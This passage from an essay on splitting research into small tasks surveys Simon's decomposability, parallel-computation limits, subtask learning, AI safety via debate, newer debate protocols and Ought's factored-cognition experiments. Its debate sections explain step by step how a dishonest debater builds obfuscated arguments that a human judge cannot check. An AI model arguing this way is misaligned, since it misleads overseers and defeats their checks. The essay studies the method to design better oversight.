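Simon applied the same idea to problem solving. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average to open by trying combinations blindly. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500, because you can set the dials one at a time. In problem solving, the equivalent of a click is a partial result that you can recognise as progress. Simon thought even the most insightful human problem solving was just trial and error guided by clues, some from such partial results and some from past experience.

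If he was right, this is encouraging for Christiano's idea that workers could find an insight by searching for it. But the search depends heavily on the clicks. Without them, workers can only test complete ideas, and would need the full fifty billion billion tries.

Simon also described what makes a system easy to divide. In a "nearly decomposable" system, the parts interact weakly but not negligibly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, fairly good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms take several days to even out. You can therefore study each room in the short run almost as if the others did not exist. Over longer periods the other rooms matter, but you need only one temperature reading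 from each to account for them.

A planner who can find boundaries like these in a research problem can assign each part to a separate group and pass occasional summaries between them. Without the summaries, the groups may do well for a while before their results stop fitting together. If the planner draws the boundaries through closely connected work, the groups will need to talk constantly, and splitting the work achieves little.

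Simon acknowledged that very few of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable. He thought such systems were common in nature because complex things evolve much faster when they can form from stable parts. It is less clear that unsolved problems are nearly decomposable, because people may have solved the easily divided ones first.

### What the next worker has to read

Different people can do the steps of a task even if each step depends on the one before. For example, one clerk can apply a day's interest and withdrawals to a bank balance and hand the new balance to the next clerk. A thousand clerks can cover a thousand days this way, one day each, and a clerk needs to know only the current balance and that day's transactions.

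Such a relay reaches its limit when workers have too much to read before they can start. Suppose each worker has an hour, and the notes on an hour's work take five minutes to read. If workers need only the previous worker's notes, each can contribute about 55 minutes of new work, and the relay can continue indefinitely. If everyone has to read all the notes so far, the second worker contributes 55 minutes, the third about 50, and each later worker 11/12 as much as the one before. The total approaches 12 hours but never exceeds it, however many workers are added. If each worker has 40 hours, the limit is 480 hours by the same calculation.

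This is a version of Zhu's worry that newcomers would spend all their time catching up. Christiano answers that a group can divide the knowledge as well as the work, which assumes that each worker will need only a few of the notes.

The notes also have to contain everything that matters. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) discusses programs that predict the next frame of a video. A program that tracks the position and motion of every object can do this with little computation. If it loses track of an object that has moved out of sight, it has to go back to the last reliable observation and replay everything since. A worker who receives incomplete notes is in the same position. Physicists know what complete notes on colliding balls contain, but notes on a research project might have to explain why an abandoned approach once looked promising, which the person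 who abandoned it may not be able to do.

A language model that writes out its reasoning works a bit like a relay. Liu and colleagues explain that a standard model can do only a fixed number of calculation steps in a row each time it produces a piece of text, but it can carry out a much longer chain by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Unlike a worker with a small self-contained subtask, however, the model can reread everything it has written so far.

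### Problems that more workers cannot hurry

A relay may be slow even if the notes are perfect. A million ten-minute steps take 19 years if each has to wait for the one before, however many people share the work. Ought's thought experiment avoids this delay by assuming that the assistants answer instantly.

Sometimes a better way of splitting the problem removes most of the waiting. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, give the example of sorting a list of *n* items with many processors. One plan is for each processor to sort part of the list, then merge the sorted parts in pairs, but a single processor has to do the last merge, which goes through the entire list. A better plan finds each item's place by counting how many items belong before it. With *n*² processors, every pair can be compared at once and the results added up in time proportional to log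 *n*. For 1,000 items, this takes a million processors and about ten rounds of addition.

For some problems, nobody has found such a trick. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size *n*. Within P, the class NC contains the problems that can be solved much faster with more processors. Their solution time grows no faster than some power of log *n*, and the number of processors needed grows no faster than some power of *n*. Greenlaw and colleagues call a problem inherently sequential if it is in P but not in NC.

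The standard candidate for a problem that has to be solved in order is the circuit value problem. The task is to work out the final output of a network of logic gates, given the input bits. Each gate combines a few earlier bits into a new one, so the obvious method is to go through the gates in order. The problem is "P-complete", which means it is in P and a fast parallel procedure can convert every other problem in P into it. A highly parallel way to evaluate circuits would therefore give us one for every problem in P.

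Most researchers believe this is impossible and that P and NC are different, but nobody has proved it. Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no problem that anyone had proved inherently sequential, and in 2025 Liu and colleagues still had to assume that such problems exist.

If the conjecture is true, the work can still be split, but adding workers won't make it much faster. A million of Zhu's "human transistors" could evaluate a circuit of a million gates by doing one gate each, but they couldn't all work at the same time.

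The workers would also need somewhere to keep their results. The shared record might grow to a million bits, even though each worker reads only a few of them. Greenlaw and colleagues trace the study of P-complete problems to Stephen Cook, who asked in 1973 whether every problem in P could be solved with memory that grows only like a power of log *n*. They described this question as still open too. So keeping each worker's context tiny may require a huge record that no worker reads in full.

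Liu and colleagues argue that many practical problems are inherently sequential, including predicting the motion of colliding bodies and probably answering mathematical questions. They point out that this concerns the worst cases, so a parallel method might still handle most of the cases that people care about, or give a good enough approximation. Voting can make a step more reliable, but it can't carry out the next step. Liu and colleagues also cite results on mathematics tests in which longer chains of reasoning beat majority votes that used the same total amount of text.

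### Learning a secret set of bits

Christiano's plan also requires models to learn from examples of people splitting problems, and here a theorem supports decomposition. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies a puzzle in which a learner sees strings of *d* bits and has to say whether the number of 1s in a fixed, secret half of the positions is odd or even. The learner can work out the rule only from examples with the correct answers.

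This is like Simon's safe without the clicks, because the learner gets no sign that a guess is nearly right. Take strings of 32 bits with 16 secret positions, which can be chosen in about 600 million ways. A learner who has found 15 of the positions still predicts no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0.

Wies and colleagues add intermediate feedback during training. They also give the learner the odd-or-even answer for the first two secret positions, the next two, and so on, then for groups of four, until they reach the whole set. For 32 bits, this makes 15 labels, including the final answer. Each label depends on only two earlier values, and the learner has only 496 pairs of positions to consider.

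They proved that, with these labels, a simple neural network can learn the puzzle in a number of training steps that grows no faster than a power of *d*. Without the labels, the number of steps grows exponentially when the network is trained by gradient descent, the standard method. They found a similar gap in an experiment with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It learned the 32-bit puzzle easily with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing about the puzzle after more than two million steps.

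The negative half of the result depends partly on the training method, because a program that treats the examples as simultaneous equations can solve this particular puzzle quickly. But Wies and colleagues have a more general result. Any problem in P has a circuit of manageable size, so a network can learn the problem efficiently if you label the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems are infeasible for any efficient learner that sees only the final answers.

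The proof gives another reason to keep each worker's context small, since the bound on training grows exponentially with the number of inputs that each step reads. It also shows that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of each step's chance of error given correct inputs, even if the errors are correlated. For 1,000 steps with a 0.0003 chance of error each, the sum is 0.3, which fits the 74% success rate calculated earlier.

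These results depend on somebody already knowing the right subtasks. To label the pairs, a teacher has to know the secret positions, which are all there is to discover. Labelling every gate likewise requires knowing the circuit. This is no obstacle to training a model on something people already know how to do, such as long multiplication, but for transformative work, Harth's problem of choosing the subtasks remains. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of labels could give a similar advantage.

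The other results also assume that somebody has already chosen the steps. Hora has a design for his watch, and the circuit value problem comes with a circuit. In the sorting example, the large gain in speed came from noticing that sorting can be done by counting. The theory of parallel computation doesn't show whether many small workers could have noticed this.

Workers can improve a theory a piece at a time, as with the clicking safe, if a half-right theory looks better than a wrong one. If the theory explains nothing until every part is in place, they are like the learner with 15 of the 16 secret bits. Many scientific theories have been useful while partly wrong, which is some reason for hope, but an expert can take years to see which part is right.

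## Why a long argument can be wrong although almost every step checks out

After the steps of an argument are found, someone else still has to check them, and a tree of a million workers produces far more steps than a person could read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped that debate would get around this by letting a human judge trust an enormous argument after seeing only a small part of it.

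### One path through the tree

Both debaters see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks.

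A full comparison would cover the beaches, the weather in February and every other destination. The debate can leave these out because each debater has a reason to give the most damaging reply available. If Bali had a worse flaw than the passport, Alice should have mentioned it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games. An amateur who can't judge the moves can still learn something from one game between two strong players by counting the score at the end.

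"AI safety via debate" examines how much a judge could learn this way by replacing the person with a program that can solve only the problems in P, which are reasonably quick to solve. If one AI system supplies evidence for its answer, this judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers come with evidence that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory no greater than some power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length, and simulations that run for an exponential number of steps within that memory.

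Another of their examples is counting primes. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice says there are 173. She must then say how many of them are below 512 and how many are not. The correct figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that figure in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done only some addition and one test. Counting the primes among numbers of up to 100 binary digits would take only 100 rounds, although there are about 10³⁰ such numbers.

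In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano extended the result to NEXP, a class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. In a proof that long, a dishonest debater could describe the same detail differently depending on which part was under discussion. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which the organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement and the opponent can question the copy later. Because the copy doesn't know what has been said since, a liar has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

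In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, a liar won less often when it had to commit to an answer at the start. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a weak judge, which was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when it didn't.

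All of this assumes the honest debater can find the lie. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's two figures is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. In the theorems, this is guaranteed because the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the experiment with digits, both programs could see the entire image. Nobody expected real debaters to have such power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that an AI's own way of understanding a problem would lead it to the right part of the tree.

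### How to argue for something false

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics questions. They accepted judges who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could presumably follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves.

At first, the dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, or used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers dealt with this by making debaters state their claims explicitly and answer cross-examination. They couldn't save a copy of a person partway through a debate, so one of their solutions was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. But they found another dishonest strategy that they could not prevent by changing the rules.

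Suppose you have to defend an answer that may be false. You choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. The subclaim should support your answer if accepted, and sound like something an honest debater would say. You then argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it. You defend each of these two statements in the same way, and so on.

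A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false conclusion and A a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So exactly one claim is false, but you can't tell which without settling A.

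The dishonest debater can split both claims again using other unsettled statements, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 claims, and still only one is false. An honest debater who can only guess which branch to follow at each split has about a one in a million chance of reaching the false claim.

When the dishonest debater gives a long, flawed argument, the honest debater can only tell the judge that the conclusion is wrong, so there must be a mistake somewhere, although each particular step is probably fine. But the dishonest debater can say exactly the same about a long, correct argument. If the judge checks a few steps of either argument, they will very likely all be correct.

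Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. The honest arguments were also hard to judge. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side.

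These results come from a small number of physics problems, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Even so, if people can construct such arguments for every question they try, an AI trained to win debates might well learn to do it too.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is a number 2,048 binary digits long that no known method can factor in practice. Quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors.

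The honest debater reports that the number failed a primality test. To prove that the test is reliable, they claim that a certain lemma is true and that it implies that any number that fails the test is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and no prime factor above X. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, these two claims are equally likely to be the false one.

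The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell which half to object to could keep halving the range until they found a factor of RSA-2048. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can insist that one of the two claims about the test must be wrong, without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this particular example would cause trouble for debate. The honest debater might be able to convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake would then be evidence that there isn't one, whereas you can learn very little from failing to find a factor. A rule could also exclude arguments like the dishonest debater's, and the proof is presumably short enough for someone to check in full.

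They could not find such a difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments. An argument isn't necessarily dishonest just because nobody would actually have come to believe the answer that way. Honest experts often reach their conclusions through shortcuts and intuitions, and then have to construct a quite different argument for a judge who doesn't share them. Length doesn't identify dishonest arguments either, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step.

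One commenter suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this dishonest type. The person who replied called this the obvious next step, but pointed out that the grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner, but be unable to prove it to a judge.

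### How many steps you have to check

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the conclusion is false. This can hold because the argument is small enough to search, or because it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is true unless many of its steps are false.

The number of random checks needed to find a flaw depends on what fraction of the steps are flawed. If there is one flaw in a million steps, checking 1,000 of them at random finds it 0.1% of the time, and you would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance. Suppose instead that at least 1% of the steps must be flawed whenever the conclusion is false. The chance that 300 random checks all miss is then at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 300 checks give you a 95% chance of finding a flaw, even in an argument of a billion steps.

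This assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would reject about three of every 300 steps in an argument with no flaws, and about six in an argument where 1% of the steps are flawed. With a couple of thousand checks, you could still tell these arguments apart fairly reliably. But if only one step in a million were flawed, the judge would wrongly reject about 10,000 correct steps for every flawed one.

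Barnes and Christiano thought that realistic debaters could only establish conclusions in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes out a complete proof of manageable length, and Arthur checks it in a reasonable time, possibly using random numbers. As far as anyone knows, MA is far smaller than PSPACE, let alone NEXP. Being limited to MA also makes debate less useful, because if the debaters can write out the whole argument, a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through it directly.

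Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Splitting a problem into pieces that people can check is therefore enough only if somebody can check all of the pieces, or knows that a false conclusion would show up in many of them.

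### Betting on where the mistake is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded with a new set of rules. In the original game, Alice splits a claim and Bob has to find the part that is wrong. In the new game, Bob only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. It goes like this:

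1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol works out what these imply about the current claim and compares this with his earlier estimate. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
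4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat the last two steps.
5. At the bottom, human judgment settles the claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she called the direction correctly.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, which is consistent with his giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and splits it in the same way, and Bob gives each new subclaim a 99% chance of being true. After six rounds, he says that the final claim has a 99.9999% chance of being true.

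The judge will almost certainly find this claim true. If Alice predicted that Bob's estimate was too low, she then gains one millionth of the stake. But one time in a million the claim is false and she loses nearly the whole stake, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has beaten the argument without knowing where the flaw is, just as a programmer can be sure that a long, messy function has bugs without knowing which lines they are on.

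If Alice is honest and Bob wrongly doubts her, she can follow his doubt down the tree. Eventually, either his estimates must become inconsistent or the judge must contradict him. Because the stakes keep rising, her gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

This doesn't work if Bob can spread his doubt across many steps. Suppose Alice has a correct argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false but that each step has a 99.9% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, and whichever step Alice chooses, his estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points. He would respond in the same way to an obfuscated argument, so the rules provide no way to tell that he is wrong this time.

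Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. You would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies to reverse the majority, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so *ρ* is 4. For an argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps, *ρ* is 1,000.

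They prove that if Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable way to split the problem, she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her reward to roughly that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly. The stability requirement makes the protocol less useful, because a true answer may fail to win if Alice has no stable argument for it. It doesn't make the protocol less safe, because Bob can limit her reward even if her arguments are unstable, so a false answer still shouldn't be rewarded.

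The result holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge is right about any particular one. The computation Bob's strategy requires grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The procedure that constructs Bob requires the correct answers as input, so nobody could run it on a problem that is too hard to solve. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

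According to a July 2026 revision, the main theorem in the original version also relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected.

### A simpler protocol and a limit

The three co-authors and Brown-Cohen have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately, or choose a subclaim to debate further.

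For example, suppose Alice argues that most papers support some claim, and says that two-thirds of them do. If half or fewer actually do, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then check one of the papers she counted as supportive, chosen at random, and have at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object to the 50-out-of-99 argument without checking anything.

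In general, Bob has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level, where *ρ* is the same sensitivity measure as before. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom at least once in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the bottom level has about 9.5 billion claims.

This protocol works for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Under the earlier rules, Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's.

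Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about human judgment. They treat the judge as a black box and assume nothing about how its answers relate to one another. If the best way to split a problem has sensitivity *ρ* at each of *d* levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of *ρᵈ* questions to the judge. For an argument that needs every step, *ρ* is the number of subclaims, so *ρᵈ* is the size of the whole tree.

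This largely confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. An argument has to be small or robust, and better debate rules alone can't change that. Further progress requires knowing something about the judgments or the debaters, for example that mistakes in a proof are easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048.

### How much has changed

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) published a plain-language account of the protocol as *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. Stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

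Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving, asked why it wasn't a bigger update. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that the problem should only stop true answers from winning, and need not let false ones win. Barnes answered that she had always seen it this way. She said that a judge can avoid rewarding obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one, but that it is hard to avoid rewarding them without also throwing out good arguments. I think she is right, at least for anyone who hopes to use debate on transformative work, because a judge who rejects every long argument is safe but not very useful.

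Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. It may rarely come up in practice, because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most true answers have a compact and stable argument. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, somebody may find a protocol for determining whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. Irving agreed with her and wanted more experiments with people. He thought most of the studies since the original ones had been too weak to detect the problem.

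Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that claims may divide into two types. Mathematical claims depend on every step of a proof, but a computer can check a formal proof. Scientific claims mostly rest on many pieces of noisy evidence, so they may have stable arguments. If so, the two types would cover a lot of research, but some important claims seem to fit neither. For example, the claim that a new reactor design is safe may depend on hundreds of judgments about materials and operators. An error in any of them could make the claim false, and nobody can write most of them as formal proofs.

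Shared mistakes weaken stable evidence just as they weaken a vote. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged that it is unclear whether a human judge could tell if pieces of evidence are independent.

The debaters also have to be evenly matched. Irving said that if Alice is a stronger model than Bob, she may make arguments that he can't defend against. The judge's errors also must not all point the same way. Another commenter asked what happens if people always rate gloomy claims as improbable, and Irving agreed that this could cause failures that have nothing to do with how the debaters play. He described both debate and amplification as faster ways of evaluating a huge computation. If the full computation would give a wrong answer because the people in it are biased, debate and amplification would give the same wrong answer even if they worked perfectly.

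### When there is no opponent

Amplification can have the same problem even though it has no dishonest debater, because a planner can split a question badly without meaning to. In the comments on *Debate update*, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. You can't always tell a tree that went wrong this way from one that used a good split and got the right answer, unless you unpack the whole tree.

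Suppose a planner wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and has not thought of using a primality test. The planner divides the possible factors into a million ranges, each equally likely to contain a factor, and asks a worker about each. Exactly one range contains the smallest factor. Each worker searches for 15 minutes, finds nothing, and reports that the range probably does not contain the smallest factor. All but one are right, and the one who is wrong has also given a sensible answer.

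If the planner treats each "probably not" as a "no", the planner concludes that the number is prime. The result is little better if the workers report that they are 99.9999% sure. A planner who assumes their answers are independent multiplies a million of these probabilities together and gets a 37% chance that the number is prime, when the right answer is zero. To avoid this, somebody has to know that exactly one of the answers is wrong, and no worker could have learned that from a single range.

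In a debate, the honest side can at least run the primality test and tell the judge that the conclusion must be false. In amplification, nobody does this unless the planner thinks to ask for a second approach. But nobody is looking for ways of splitting the problem that hide mistakes either, so these may be less common than in debate. This is less reassuring if a model learns from the combined answers, as in the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, because it may learn the mistakes too.

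## Experiments in which people worked on fragments

Christiano had suggested experiments to make progress on his dispute with Yudkowsky, and Ought ran several between 2018 and 2020. The language models of the time were too weak for open-ended reasoning, so people did the subtasks. They wrote programs, answered questions about texts and judged arguments while seeing only a small part of the work.

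### Ten minutes each

The simplest experiment was a relay, which ran from September to November 2018. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left the notes and code for the next one. Nobody told the programmers how to divide the work, because Ben Goldhaber, who ran the relay for Ought, wanted to see what strategies they would come up with.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are 190,569,291, too many to list by hand, but a short program can count them once you see how to build the count up from smaller numbers. The website checks whether your answer is right. The organisers thought one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, and they expected the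 relay to be much slower.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem, so many problems got no more work than one person might have needed. Fifteen problems never had more than five players.

Players did well on a few problems. Three players solved Prize Strings in at most half an hour of work, near the fast end of the estimate for one person. Seven made good progress on Empty Chairs but didn't finish it. After 13 turns on A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001, but it still counted as a failure.

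The longest chain had 41 players with up to ten minutes each, or almost seven hours in total. They had to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that use every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by 1. Their program recorded the digits it had used, but one line left out the first digit. The players made substantial progress but kept adding to code that nobody had checked, the equivalent of an unchecked subassembly in Simon's parable. The bug was still there at the end of the chain, because ten minutes was too short to understand a program of that size and also find the mistake.

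One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes, as Zhu had expected would happen to ten-minute workers. The player did best when somebody had left a self-contained task. On one problem about primes, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without understanding the rest of the problem.

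Ought (2018) reported that spending part of a turn tidying the notes for the next player helped, as did writing tests for finished parts. Players usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to make as much progress as possible themselves. Some of them could not have solved the problems alone either, so Ought found it hard to tell which failures were due to splitting the work.

The organisers made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Most of the problems remained unsolved, so the hours spent on them are only a minimum for what the relay would have needed. The organisers concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems like these than people working alone, and that experienced teams might do better.

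### Reading questions in 90 seconds

At the end of 2018, Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which people split questions into trees of subquestions. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, Soares's institute and similar organisations. Most of the questions were reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each subtask.

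Ought estimated that questions which take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or about 12 times as long. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Some of the difficulty came from the frantic pace, and Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters, instead of limiting their time. It also introduced "oracles", people with full information and unlimited time who answered the subquestions that everyone already expected the group to be able to answer.

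Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more time and practice. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part. It also said the experiments were exploratory and meant mainly to teach it how to run better ones.

Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers in March 2019, according to its *What we do and why* (2019). One reason was that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a completed Sudoku. Christiano's fallback for creative insight relied on the same idea.

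In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album after reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible but wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. Another judge with the same reading limit then had to decide which answer was honest, perhaps by asking further questions. The experts could mislead a judge in many ways, but they couldn't misquote the review.

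These trees became very large too. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions for over two months without settling which answer was right. Ought then tried a version in which the experts agreed to pursue a single branch, as in debate. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies they found were too specific to the rules and to music reviews. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

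### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its next experiment, Ought (2020) replaced the back-and-forth questioning with short written arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

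Each judge saw only one step. Some saw a subclaim and the quotations about it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, averaged 4.2 steps.

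Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. When they had to guess, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. Judging the arguments step by step did better, but how much better depended on how the judges' estimates were combined. At the best settings Ought found, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and rejected 24 of the 25 false ones, so it was right about 34 of 49.

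But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. They in effect let a single judge reject a step by giving it a probability below 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, in which about three quarters of the judges had to rate a step above 50%, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it was right about 28 of the 49. Tossing a coin for each claim would do at least that well about one time in five.

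It isn't clear that splitting the arguments into more steps helped, either. A one-step version, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, was right 65% of the time at its own best settings, compared with 69% for the longer arguments. Some judges of the longer arguments could also read slightly more text at once.

Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted under the more ordinary rule. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation would show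 what the argument had left out.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called them "kids" and "brats". The whole review makes clear that the critic meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. But the evidence for this was scattered, so the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation.

These two mistakes need different remedies. In the first case, a careful judge could have noticed the gap between the subclaims and the claim. In the second, the judge needed information that wasn't in the step, so even a perfect judge might have been misled. Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims as well as quote, which might help with both mistakes but would make the argument longer.

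Indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 rejections of true claims. One review described a decent woman who puts up with a racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book. No single sentence said much about the film's quality, but the paragraph made it clear that the critic liked it. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

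Requiring every step to pass also becomes a stricter test as arguments get longer. At the best settings, 42% of the true arguments passed. If the steps passed independently, each had about an 81% chance of passing. At that rate, a true argument of 30 steps, about as long as one of the honest arguments in the physics debates, would pass only once in 500 attempts. Better judges and clearer steps would raise this figure, but the improvement would have to be large.

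Ought warned against applying the results to other kinds of claims. Its staff wrote the arguments themselves and deliberately chose claims that suited short arguments. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which suggests that they didn't fully understand their task.

### Seven programmers and a finished design

Software researchers have had more success with microtask programming, in which developers write a program through tasks that take a few minutes each. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers work on the software behind an online shop. Half worked alone in the usual way. The others worked in two groups of seven, using software that gave each person one small task at a time.

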